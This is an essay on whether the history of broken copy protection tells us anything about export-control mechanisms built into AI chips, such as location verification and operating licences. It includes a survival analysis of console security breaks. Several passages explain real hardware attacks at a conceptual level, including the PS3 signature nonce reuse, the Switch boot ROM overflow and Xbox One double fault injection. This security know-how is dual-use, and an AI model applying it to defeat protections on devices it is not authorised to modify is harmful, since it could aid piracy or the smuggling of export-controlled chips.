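# Is "DRM always gets broken" the right lesson for AI chip governance?

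## What does the saying claim, and why is it applied to AI chips?

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that limits what the owner of a copy or device can do with it. Its most familiar form is copy protection. Film studios encrypted DVDs, for example, and console makers built machines that run only games they have approved. People often sum up the history of these efforts as "DRM always gets broken". The saying has recently come up in debates about AI chips, the processors that train and run AI systems. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced of these chips to China, and some lawmakers and researchers want the chips to help enforce the restriction by reporting their location or by running only with a current permission. Sceptics reply that buyers will crack these features, just as they have always cracked DRM.

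DRM is hard to secure because the customer has both the locked film and the key. Ordinary encryption protects a message between two people from a third who lacks the key. But a studio that sells a disc must also let the customer own a player with the key inside it, or the customer couldn't watch the film. The customer can then search the player for the key for as long as they like, so the designer has to treat the user as a possible attacker.

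Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, gave the saying one of its best-known early forms in 2001, when he compared uncopyable digital files to water that isn't wet. Computers work by copying data, so a computer can copy any file it can play. In a 2004 talk at Microsoft's research division, Cory Doctorow, a novelist who then worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that every DRM system gives its attackers the scrambled content, the method of unscrambling it and the key, so the secret is no longer secret. He said such systems usually lasted minutes or days, and only rarely months.

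The version that applies most easily to chips came later. In *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, Schneier (2021) wrote that he did not think anyone could build a hack-proof computer system, especially one that is physically in the hackers' hands. He was responding to a hacking group's claim that it had the keys to decrypt the console's firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware). He also cited a 1999 paper that he and Adam Shostack wrote about smart cards, which also carry secrets that their holders must not learn. His remark is an opinion, and it is weaker than the saying, because a system that is not hack-proof can still hold for longer than anyone needs it to. In the PlayStation case, the keys let people read the firmware, but it was not yet known whether pirated games would follow.

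### From discs to data centres

Interest in chip controls grew because enforcement by paperwork had worked poorly. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a shell company in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that shipments can range from a handful of GPUs, the processors that run most AI, to as many as 10,000. The Financial Times traced about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that reached China in three months. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that polices exports, has few people to investigate this smuggling.

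Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. He has since changed his position. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him telling the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believes smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

A chip control is a mechanism in an AI chip, its firmware or its enclosure that reports or limits where or how the chip is used. In the literature, it is also called a "hardware-enabled mechanism" or "on-chip governance". Four kinds come up often, and they don't all depend on the same thing staying intact.

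Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity or the software it runs, which a remote party can check. The manufacturer puts a private key in each chip and vouches for the matching public key. A verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip signs that number, along with a fingerprint of its firmware if the verifier wants one, and the verifier checks the signature against the public key. The number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old answer. According to Grunewald, modern GPUs can already attest to their identity this way. The scheme depends on the private key staying inside the chip, since anyone who extracts it can impersonate that chip from another machine. Much as with DRM, the owner physically possesses a secret that the owner must not learn.

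Location verification builds on attestation. It means checking roughly where a chip is, usually from how fast it answers servers at known places, and it has drawn the most policy attention of the four, including a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. A "landmark" server sends a signal, the chip returns a signed answer, and the server measures the round trip. No signal outruns light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so for a round trip of *t* milliseconds the distance *d* obeys

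*d* ≤ 150 × *t* kilometres.

Suppose an exporter's records place a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server there receives the chip's answer in 5 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 750 kilometres of the server, which rules out Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away. The owner can only delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away than it is. To make a distant chip look close, someone would have to put its private key on another device near the server.

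The method gives only a rough location because signals in real cables travel slower than light in a vacuum and take detours, which widens the circle of possible locations. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told Reuters in 2025 that the result would be a general, country-level location. That is enough for a rule about countries. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. The cost looks small next to the trade it would regulate. Transformer reports IAPS estimates of under a million dollars for the firmware update, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used rented Google cloud servers instead.

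An operating licence goes further, because it can switch a chip off. It is a signed permission that a chip needs to run and that must be renewed. In a typical design, the issuer signs a short message naming the chip and an expiry date. The chip's firmware checks the signature, and the chip stops or slows down if the licence isn't renewed by that date. A 2025 plan by Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, would have kept chips from booting without a proper licence, according to Tech.co's *New Bipartisan Bill Takes Aim at Nvidia Chip Smuggling*. The issuer's signing key never enters the chip, so the owner can't extract it from there. An attacker has to make the chip skip the check or accept a false date. Nvidia has said publicly that "kill switches" in GPUs are a bad idea. An operating licence is close to a kill switch, although location checks don't need one.

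Tamper-evident enclosures, the least electronic of the four, retain traces of interference that an inspector can find. One example is a seal with a random pattern that the manufacturer has photographed. Tamper-resistant enclosures are meant to make interference hard to carry out, for example by wiping the chip's keys when someone drills into the casing. A seal won't stop someone with tools and a few hours, and it is useful only if someone inspects it.

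### Where policy stands in December 2026

These ideas are now close to becoming American law, at least in part, through the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties, including Foster, followed with their own version on 15 May (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The bill as introduced gave 180 days for implementation, but by March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had extended the deadline. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips.

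That term is broad. It covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, as well as periodic audits at the buyer's site, and Commerce would choose among them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three tracking options: facility inspections, attestations made by companies (which are different from a chip's signed statements), and location pings, which are the toughest. The DRM argument therefore applies to only some of what the Act allows. Jailbreaking can't defeat an auditor's count of serial numbers, although Rehman, who disclaims any legal training, points out that an audit on a predictable schedule gives the owner time to move things before the auditor arrives.

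In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence authorization act. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections. The last lawmaker whose agreement the package needed, Banking Committee chair Senator Tim Scott, approved it on 3 December, and the text was due within days (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence authorization every year for more than half a century, so the bill's chances look good, but it was not yet law as of 4 December.

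The chip industry has opposed it throughout. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade bodies asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review, in an account published on 12 November 2026, that Nvidia had said something else in private. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster said the company's people "never put anything in writing" but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster plans a stricter bill for the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU.

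This is one man's recollection of unrecorded conversations, and he is a cosponsor of the bill. Nvidia's conduct since then makes his account easier to believe. On 30 November the company said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, a software tool that had been largely optional. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* explains that the tool lets operators verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate that the tool helps to detect and prevent smuggling, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

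Showing that the technology can be built answers the trade association's objection but not the DRM sceptic's, since Sony was also able to build protections for the PlayStation. The sceptic wants to know what happens when the chips' operator is the smuggler. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could show which country chips were in, but would not elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

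### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the argument from DRM has three premises:

1. Every DRM scheme fell.
2. Chip controls are the same kind of thing as DRM.
3. A control that falls is worthless.

If all three are true, controls on AI chips are a waste of effort.

The first is a claim about history, and one protection that outlasted its product's commercial life would weaken it. How strong the claim is depends largely on what counts as a break. Broadly, a break is any working way around a protection, whether it opens a single device in a laboratory, one software version, or a whole model line. The saying is persuasive mainly because of breaks that open a whole model line, especially class breaks, which, once found, work on every device of a type with almost no further effort. The saying also sets no time limit, so a console first opened ten years after it left the shops counts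 as broken, just like one opened in its first week. Doctorow's version, that breaks take minutes or days and rarely months, is a stronger claim and much easier to check.

The second premise is true only if chip controls share the features that made DRM fail. They share a big one, since the owner has the device and unlimited time to attack it. Chris Rohlf, a security engineer, and other critics have this similarity in mind when they compare chip controls with DRM. But Schneier's 2001 point about files doesn't apply to chips, because nobody can copy a GPU. Someone who cracks a film can supply it to the whole world, while someone who breaks the controls on a GPU unlocks only that one, unless the method is a class break, meaning that it works on every chip of the same design. Chip controls may also face stronger attackers than DRM did, since a government that wants to break them would have far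 more money and equipment than a games pirate.

The third premise, that a control loses all its value the first time anyone breaks it anywhere, matters most to the argument and is defended least. People in other trades don't reason this way. Safe makers sell safes rated by how many minutes they resist attack. They expect a burglar with the right tools to get in eventually, but consider the delay worth paying for. The premise can be tested on three measures: delay, cost per device and detection.

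Delay is the time between a control's first use and the point when the people it is meant to stop have a working way to break it. Delay matters more when goods lose value quickly, as AI chips do because each new generation outperforms the last. Congress is already thinking in terms of delay. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the three measures in the defence package, would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Blackwell, an advanced Nvidia generation, for at least 18 months. A control that took 18 months to break would last as long as the minimum ban.

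The attacker's cost per device is the one-time cost of finding the break divided by the number of devices opened, plus the cost of opening each one. Suppose a break costs $10 million to find and $500 per chip to apply. A smuggler with 10,000 GPUs would pay $1,500 a chip, while a smuggler with eight would pay more than $1 million a chip. After a class break, the $500 falls to almost nothing, leaving only the cost of finding the break.

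Detection means that someone notices the break and can act on it. This was of little use in copy protection, since a studio that learned of a cracked film could not recall the copies. The Chip Security Act relies on it heavily. The committee's text calls for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", and a chip can meet that standard without ever refusing to run. If a smuggler disables the location check and the chip stops responding, the exporter at least knows which buyer to question. It would be much worse if someone used a stolen key to keep responding from Kuala Lumpur while the chip ran in Shenzhen, because nobody would know to investigate.

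## Was every copy-protection scheme in fact broken?

Hackers have broken every well-known scheme in some sense, but they have permanently broken fewer than the saying "DRM always gets broken" suggests. The table below includes eleven games consoles, from the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) of 1985 to the Switch 2 of 2025. All eleven have had a public break of some kind, and seven have had one that the maker could not undo with a software update. The other four include the PlayStation 4, which is now thirteen years old.

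The textbook version of the saying makes an exception for schemes that keep some critical code out of users' reach. *Copyright and DRM* (Anderson 2020), a chapter of a standard work on security engineering, describes how PC programs in the 1980s checked for a dongle (a small device plugged into the computer) or for some oddity on the original disk. Hobbyists deleted the checks, many of them for sport, and raced to post the unprotected versions. The industry learned that "kids with debuggers will always break your scheme eventually" unless some critical code sits where users can't copy it, such as in a dongle or on a remote server. Anderson gives this as one reason why consoles and iPhones run only signed code (code that carries the maker's cryptographic signature). Consoles are a fairer test for AI chips than PC software is, because the console maker also designs the hardware.

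### Fifteen schemes and their first breaks

Most of the launch years and causes for the consoles come from *Breaking the console*, a history by embedded-systems engineer Sergio Prado on sergioprado.blog. A "first public break" here is the first published method that, on at least some devices, ran copied or unlicensed games, unlocked protected video, or took over an operating system. The piracy column is a rough judgement.

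| Scheme | Launch | First public break | What the break covered | Could an update fix it? | Mass piracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES lockout chip | 1985 | 1988 | Any console, using cartridges with a cloned chip | No | Mostly unlicensed games, not copies |
| PlayStation discs | 1994 | 1995 | Any console with an added chip | No | Yes |
| DVD encryption (CSS) | 1996 | 1999 | All discs | No | Yes |
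| HDCP (video cables) | 2000 | 2001 on paper, 2010 in practice | All version 1 devices | No | Little, as pirates had easier sources |
| Xbox | 2001 | 2002 | Any console with an added chip | No | Yes |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 2006 | Copied discs, through the DVD drive | Not reliably | Yes |
| Blu-ray encryption (AACS) | 2006 | 2007 | Discs already on sale | For later discs, until the next leak | Yes |
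| Wii | 2006 | 2007 | Any console with an added chip | No | Yes |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 2010 | Consoles that could run Linux | Yes, but not the key leak that followed | Some |
| Widevine (streaming) | About 2013 in browsers | 2019 | The software-only tier | Yes | Yes |
| PlayStation 4 | 2013 | 2015 | Consoles on old firmware | Yes | Limited |
| Switch | 2017 | 2018 | Every console sold until then | No | Limited |
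| PlayStation 5 | 2020 | 2022 | Consoles on old firmware | Yes | Limited until autumn 2026 |
| Xbox Series | 2020 | 2024 | The system that runs apps, not games | Yes | No |
| Switch 2 | 2025 | 2026 | Consoles without the November 2026 update | Yes | Too early to tell |

None of these schemes was broken within days, so Doctorow's stronger claim is wrong for this group. The Wii was broken fastest, in about three months, while the DVD encryption, CSS, lasted nearly three years. Doctorow's claim is easier to defend if the time is measured from each new film's release, because once CSS was broken, anyone could copy a new disc on the day it came out.

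Copy-protection schemes have been broken for different reasons. The NES had a chip that exchanged a stream of bits with a matching chip in every licensed cartridge, and it reset the console if the two fell out of sync. Both chips ran the same program, and the scheme depended on outsiders not knowing that program, rather than on a secret key. Atari's publishing arm, Tengen, cloned the chip, and a court later found that Atari's lawyers had obtained a copy of the program from the US Copyright Office on a false pretext. The PlayStation's disc drive checked for a signal that home CD writers couldn't reproduce. Hobbyists soldered in a "modchip" that supplied the signal, and the console then ran whatever was on the disc.

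CSS, the DVD scheme, used short keys and a weak cipher, and one software player's key was poorly protected. A program called DeCSS came out in October 1999, and the studios could not replace CSS without making every existing player useless. HDCP encrypts video between a player and a screen. In 2001 Scott Crosby and colleagues showed that the keys from about 40 devices were enough to work out the master key, because simple equations linked all the device keys. Someone published the master key nine years later. The designers of AACS expected leaks and could block a leaked player key from working on future discs, but hackers kept finding new keys.

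In 2019, the researcher David Buchanan broke the software-only tier of Widevine, Google's copy-protection system for streamed video. Many services send only lower-resolution video to that tier, so the break did not expose their higher-resolution video.

### How three consoles fell

Microsoft lost control of the first Xbox because a secret key had to travel between two chips. The console's first code sat in a boot ROM, which is fixed in silicon at the factory and cannot be changed later. That code held the secret key to everything loaded after it. The boot ROM would have been safest inside the main processor, but *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil 2005) explains that Microsoft was using cheap off-the-shelf processors and could not add anything to them. Microsoft put the boot ROM in a neighbouring chip instead, so the key crossed the wires between the two chips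 unencrypted each time the console started. A former Microsoft employee confirmed to hackers that the developers thought nobody could read such a fast connection, but Andrew Huang, a doctoral student at MIT with access to a good hardware lab, built a device that could read it.

Publishing the secret exposed a second mistake. The boot ROM was supposed to check that nobody had altered the next piece of code, but Microsoft had switched to a cipher that couldn't do this. The check compared the last four bytes and would pass almost any change before them. Modchips followed within months. Both errors came from trying to save money or space, and the designers had also misjudged what equipment their attackers would have.

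Sony's failure with the PlayStation 3 was mathematical. Sony signed its software with a private key that never left the company, and each console held only the matching public key. The signing method also needs a fresh random number every time. In simplified form, each signature gives an outsider one equation,

*s* × *k* = *z* + *r* × *d*,

where *s* and *r* are the two published parts of the signature, *z* is a fingerprint of the signed software, *d* is the private key and *k* is the random number. (The arithmetic is done modulo a large known prime.) Only *d* and *k* are unknown. If *k* is new each time, every extra signature brings an extra unknown, and the outsider never catches up. Sony used the same *k* every time. Two signatures then give two equations in the same two unknowns, and anyone can solve them.

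A group called fail0verflow revealed the error in December 2010, and the hacker George Hotz then published a private key. Anyone could use it to sign software that the consoles would accept as Sony's own. Sony sued Hotz and later settled. It could not easily revoke the key, because the consoles' most basic checks relied on it.

This case bears directly on operating licences for AI chips. Sony's signing key never entered the console, but it leaked through the signatures, which were public. Keeping an issuer's signing key off the chip is therefore not an advantage over Sony's DRM, and it does not guarantee that the key stays secret.

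The Switch had an ordinary programming bug in the boot ROM of its main chip, Nvidia's Tegra X1. The code failed to check the length of a message it received over USB. In 2018 the security researcher Kate Temkin and a team called ReSwitched disclosed that an attacker could use an overlong message to take control before the chip had verified any signature. Software updates can't change a boot ROM, so Nintendo could fix the bug only in consoles it had yet to build. Every console with the original chip is permanently vulnerable, according to sergioprado.blog.

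Better engineers would probably have avoided these particular mistakes, since the danger of reusing a random number was well known by 2006. But the Switch appeared sixteen years after the first Xbox and still had an elementary bug in its first few kilobytes of code. Designers of a chip control should therefore expect to make mistakes of their own, and should put as little as possible where they can't repair it.

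### What counts as "broken"?

In a 2019 talk, Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer who had worked on Xbox security, called the PlayStation 4 uncracked. By then, hackers had been publishing ways to take over its operating system for more than three years, and some owners were playing copied games. Chen's claim is consistent with this if "cracked" means that the hardware's security has been broken. The published methods attacked software, such as the web browser, and Sony blocked them with updates, though owners could still play copied games on old consoles they kept offline. According to sergioprado.blog, there is no widely documented public break of the PlayStation 4's hardware root of trust, the fixed component on which every later check depends.

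The PlayStation 5 could be considered broken from any of at least five dates. In November 2021, a year after its launch, a group said it had the keys to read the firmware, a claim that prompted Schneier's remark about hack-proof systems. In October 2022 hackers published a way to take over the operating system on older firmware. At the end of 2025 someone published the console's boot ROM keys. Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped* called the leak unpatchable but said it did not enable an immediate jailbreak, meaning a removal of the maker's software restrictions. HotHardware's *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak* declared the console "essentially" cracked. Eight months later, Parreno (2026), in *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon*, wrote that it "might finally" be getting jailbroken.

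The jailbreak Parreno had in mind, Relapse, came out in late September 2026. According to TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026), it worked on most firmware, but not on an update about two weeks old, and most consoles then in shops were vulnerable. Users were already playing a game released that month without paying for it.

Guyot (2026) reported in *À un mois de GTA VI, Sony place les possesseurs de PS5* that Sony responded by making people choose between using Relapse and going online, which required firmware that blocks it. Hackers then turned to the newer versions. Sony released firmware 14.20 after reports that hackers had already cracked 14.10, and within hours someone was running code on 14.20 as well. Harper (2026) described that last break as partial in *Sony Patches PS5 Again*. The code had only the permissions of an ordinary application and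 did not control the operating system.

*Grand Theft Auto VI* came out on 19 November and required PS5 firmware 14.23. A week later, *GTA 6 tournerait déjà sur des PS5 jailbreakées* (Matteo, 2026) reported a two-minute Reddit video that appeared to show the game running on 13.40, and users claimed success with 11.60 too. One anonymous video is weak evidence, but it is plausible that someone decrypted the game's files and adapted them to older firmware. If so, a single decrypted copy was enough to get around a rule that Sony enforced on every console, which is an old problem with files that has no counterpart for GPUs.

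As of early December 2026, people can pirate new games on a PlayStation 5 that still runs old firmware, but no published exploit appears to work on a fully updated one.

The Switch 2 is in a similar position after a much shorter life. On 22 October 2026 a developer known as pepsipu demonstrated a jailbreak that worked through a programming tool sold in Nintendo's shop. It could add new characters to *Mario Kart World* but could not run copied games (Parreno 2026, *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time*). Four days later hackers could copy games off the console. Nintendo closed the hole on 10 November, which it could do because the flaw was in software (Walker 2026, *Nintendo Shuts Down Switch 2 Jailbreak, Sending Hackers Back To Square One*). On 25 November GamesRadar+'s *The era of Switch 2 piracy is here* described a new tool that lets already jailbroken consoles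 play the copies, though it is experimental and could ruin the console. Nintendo's patch still blocks the jailbreak on consoles that installed it, so the Switch 2's protection is broken on some consoles and not others.

Sometimes the answer also depends on how much trouble the user will go to. Within about six months of the Xbox 360's launch, owners could play copied discs by altering the DVD drive. In 2011 hackers found a hardware attack that made the console skip a security check, and Microsoft could fix that only in later models. *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years* (Rob, 2026) reports that a lasting method that needed no hardware work arrived only in October 2026. A specialist with a soldering iron being able to open one console doesn't mean that every owner can open theirs, and that difference is most of what matters to the maker.

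### Why "eventually" can't lose

Walker ends his article on the Switch 2 by saying that crackers will find a way "because eventually they always do", though it could take many years. A crack would confirm this prediction, but no observation could prove it wrong, because a console that is still uncracked in 2040 could be cracked later.

The prediction that every protection is eventually broken could be correct and still be of little use. Suppose a protection has the same probability *p* of being broken in each year. The chance that it survives *t* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*t*</sup>, which shrinks towards zero for any *p* above zero, and the average time until it is broken is 1/*p* years. At *p* = 0.5 it lasts two years on average, and at *p* = 0.02 it lasts fifty. Both protections are eventually broken, but only the second would outlive the product it protects. Deciding whether a protection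 is worth having therefore requires estimating *p* or, better, how the chance of a break changes as the protection ages.

That estimate will make protections look weaker than they are if it uses only devices that have already been broken, because it leaves out the ones that have lasted longest. If a console has gone six years without being broken, we know its protection lasts at least six years. Counting it as permanently secure would make protections look too strong, because someone may break it next week. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. They record each of those patients as an unfinished observation, which shows only that the patient survived at least as long as the researchers followed them.

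Eleven consoles are a small sample, but enough to show the method. The film schemes don't fit well, because an "update" means something different for a disc that someone already owns. The first column of figures uses the same definition of a break as the table of schemes. The second counts only breaks that no software update could remove from consoles already sold. A plus sign marks an observation that was still unfinished in early December 2026. All figures are approximate.

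| Console | Months to first break | Months to a break no update could undo |
|---|---|---|
| Wii | 3 | 3 |
| Xbox | 6 | 6 |
| Xbox 360 | 6 | 6 |
| PlayStation | 12 | 12 |
| Switch | 13 | 13 |
| Switch 2 | 16 | 18+ |
| PlayStation 5 | 23 | 72+ |
| PlayStation 4 | 25 | 156+ |
| NES | 38 | 38 |
| PlayStation 3 | 38 | 49 |
| Xbox Series | 44 | 72+ |

All eleven consoles in the first column were eventually broken, so their survival times can be summarized directly. The median console lasted 16 months. Four of the eleven (36%) lasted more than two years, and none lasted four. These figures are the best support for the saying that DRM always gets broken.

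The second column needs what statisticians call a Kaplan–Meier estimate. Each time a console falls, the estimate multiplies the share still standing by the fraction of consoles that survived that moment, out of those still under observation. Eleven consoles were under observation when the Wii fell, and ten survived, which gives 10/11. Two of those ten fell at six months, which gives 8/10. The Switch 2 counts among the survivors up to month 18 and then drops out without counting as a failure, so only five consoles remain under observation when the NES falls at month 38. The whole product is

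10/11 × 8/10 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 4/5 × 3/4 ≈ 0.33.

By this estimate, about 55% of consoles go their first two years without a break that the maker can't repair, and about a third go five. The median time to such a break is 38 months. Counting only the seven consoles that had one would lower the median to 12 months.

### How far to trust the estimate

With only eleven consoles, a standard 95% confidence interval for the two-year figure runs from about 25% to 84%. The estimates also depend on debatable choices, such as whether to treat the leak of the PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys as a permanent break. Doing so would lower the estimated share of consoles still unbroken from a third to about a fifth from the time of the leak, which came just after the five-year mark and so would not change the five-year figure. The sample also leaves out the Xbox One, which held for more than a decade, and recent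 iPhones, so it probably overrepresents protection that was broken quickly.

Permanent breaks have also become less common over time, which the average does not show. All six consoles launched before 2013 suffered a break that no update could undo, half of them within six months. Only one of the five launched since then, the Switch, has suffered one. This is partly because newer consoles have had less time to be broken, as the Switch 2 is only 18 months old. But the PlayStation 4, the PlayStation 5 and the Xbox Series have each already gone longer without such a break than any of the six older consoles did. AI chips with modern security would presumably resemble the newer group more than the NES, although five consoles are a small sample.

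A copy-protection scheme can last because it is strong or because few capable people try to break it. Steil suggests that the first Xbox was broken before its rivals partly because more people were trying. Microsoft shut out Linux enthusiasts and amateur developers along with pirates, and all three groups worked on defeating the same protection. Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, so the Linux enthusiasts left it alone. The PlayStation 3 also ran Linux at first. Sony removed the feature in April 2010, after Hotz had used it in the first break of the console's security, and its master key was public within a year.

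Breaks also become public later than they happen. According to Parreno's account of the PlayStation 5 jailbreak, the person behind Relapse reported the two flaws to a bug-bounty programme and learned that someone else had found them first. PlayGround.ru's *GTA 6 не получится запустить бесплатно* reported that in November 2026 the makers of a jailbreak for firmware 14.22 decided not to release it. Hobbyists usually publish eventually because they want the credit. Smugglers would have no such reason, so a record built from hobbyists' announcements will overstate how long a protection holds against people who keep quiet.

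The historical record may also understate how easily future protections will be broken, because AI is making the work easier. Harper (2026) reports in *Nintendo Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip* that the October 2026 jailbreak was partly the work of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic's Claude contributed heavily to the tool that plays copied games, and GamesRadar+ credits AI with dramatically speeding up console hacking in general. Manufacturers can use the same systems to find their own bugs before release, which may offset this advantage for software but doesn't help with a boot ROM that has already left the factory.

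## Why did the Xbox One and recent iPhones hold for years?

Microsoft launched the Xbox One in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its boot ROM until March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a method that no update can undo. Adding this console to the survival estimate raises the share that go five years without such a break from about 33% to about 39%, while the median survival time stays at 38 months. The Xbox One is worth a close look because both sides have described their work in public.

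There are two competing explanations for the twelve years. One credits the design, and the other is that hardly anyone tried.

### An attack had to cost more than ten games

In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), Microsoft engineer Tony Chen agreed with the sceptics that hackers had modified every earlier console to play pirated games. He argued that this trend had ended, because the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had each gone almost six years uncracked.

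His team assumed that the attacker would be the console's owner, and tried to make an attack unprofitable rather than impossible. According to an attendee's notes on the talk, 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), defeating the protection had to cost more than ten games, or about $600. That target made sense because most owners would gain little from a break except free games, but it was not meant to stop someone for whom a break was worth a million dollars.

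The $600 target determined which attacks the team worried about. According to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on circuit boards (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), reading or altering the signals on a board takes a soldering iron and some cheap electronics, so Chen treated "every exposed pin" as a place to attack. Altering the inside of the main chip, a 28-nanometre AMD part, takes equipment that semiconductor manufacturers use, so the team trusted the inside of that chip and almost nothing else.

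Most of the design follows from that decision. The designers assumed that the console's hard drive and memory could be tampered with, so the chip encrypted what it stored there and checked what it read back. The first Xbox had sent a secret key across the board unencrypted. In the Xbox One, a small security processor inside the main chip handled all the keys, and no other part of the chip could read them. This also fixed a weakness of the Xbox 360, whose main processor could read important secrets, so an attacker who took it over could get them too.

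The Xbox One ran games, system functions and hardware drivers in separate compartments, each with its own key for encrypting memory. If a hacker took over one compartment and wrote something into another's memory, the second would decrypt it as nonsense. Harrison and colleagues note that server processors now use the same technique to separate customers who share a machine. Microsoft also based much of a security feature in its cloud service on the console, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Azure’s Hardware Security Feature Takes Cues from Xbox One*. Microsoft's Dave Weston called the console the company's most secure product ever.

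The team also planned for some of these layers to fail. Gaasedelen described every obvious target as "disposable" in the abstract of his 2026 RE//verse talk, *Hacking the Xbox One*. The keys changed between firmware versions, so a hacker who broke one version could not use that break to decrypt later updates or games. The chip also contained fuses, tiny switches that it could set once and never reset, which stopped owners from going back to an older version with a known hole.

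The boot ROM was the exception, because Microsoft could not replace it after the chip left the factory. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the ROM's executable code at about 19 kilobytes. Microsoft kept the code short and reviewed it heavily, and Gaasedelen's attack did not rely on a programming bug in it.

Correct code can still fail if the hardware running it malfunctions. In fault injection, an attacker causes a malfunction by physically disturbing the chip, for example through its power supply. If a program is meant to stop when a signature is wrong, a disturbance at the right instant may make the chip skip the instruction to stop. Hackers had done this to the Xbox 360, using the console's diagnostic signals to find the right instant and slowing the processor so that they could hit it.

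Microsoft removed both aids from the Xbox One and added obstacles. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, an account of Gaasedelen's talk, describes 37 random pauses in the boot ROM. They made up about half of the roughly 300,000 instructions it ran, so the right moment to attack changed with every start-up. Thirteen checkpoints reset the chip if they detected a missing step. Microsoft also divided the boot ROM into compartments so that a fault in one routine would not expose the rest.

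### Two faults in one start-up

The first partial break came in 2024 and bypassed the boot ROM. It gave hackers control of the operating system that runs apps on both the Xbox One and the newer Xbox Series consoles, but not of the host system above it. The programmer landr0id, who worked on one such exploit, said in crtasm's forum thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* that the exploit's makers would probably not consider it a proper hack of the console. But other hackers used it to obtain decrypted games, which its makers had not expected. The compartments kept the attackers out of the most privileged software but did not stop them from obtaining some of the content the console was supposed to protect.

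Gaasedelen started on the boot ROM in early 2024. According to The CyberSec Guru, he had never carried out a fault-injection attack before. Microsoft had left diagnostic code in the boot ROM and disabled it with fuses. His first success was to bypass those fuses by briefly cutting the chip's power at the right moment. This turned the chip's diagnostic signals back on, so he could follow what the boot ROM was doing.

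The finished attack, which he named Bliss, briefly collapses the chip's power supply twice during one start-up. The first fault makes the chip skip the step that turns on the compartments. The second makes it run the attacker's code. Both happen before the chip checks any signatures, so the attacker controls everything that loads afterwards.

Each fault works about 1% of the time, by Semiconductor Engineering's account. If the attacker could land them in separate start-ups, the two together would take about 200 attempts on average. But both have to land in the same one, and if they succeed independently the chance of that is

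0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9999<sup>*n*</sup>, which reaches 50% after about 6,900 attempts and 95% after about 30,000.

A single fault would take about 100 attempts on average, so requiring two in the same start-up raised the average to about 10,000. That would be impractical for someone restarting the console by hand, but a cheap circuit can do it automatically. The CyberSec Guru reports that the attack took between one and thirty minutes, which fits that average if the equipment made about ten attempts a second. Finding the right timing took much longer. Gaasedelen ran millions of automated restarts, which wore out several memory chips. He also used AI extensively to write software imitations of the boot ROM, so he could rehearse attacks without the hardware.

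Bliss lets users decrypt the console's firmware and games and run any software on it. Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* explains that it requires soldering a small controller to the circuit board and removing some components. Bliss did not come with a ready-made way to play pirated games, and Gaasedelen said his aims were repair and preservation. TechSpot reported speculation that someone would turn the method into a modchip. The parts are cheap, so the protection on these consoles has now failed by Chen's $600 standard, at least for owners who can solder.

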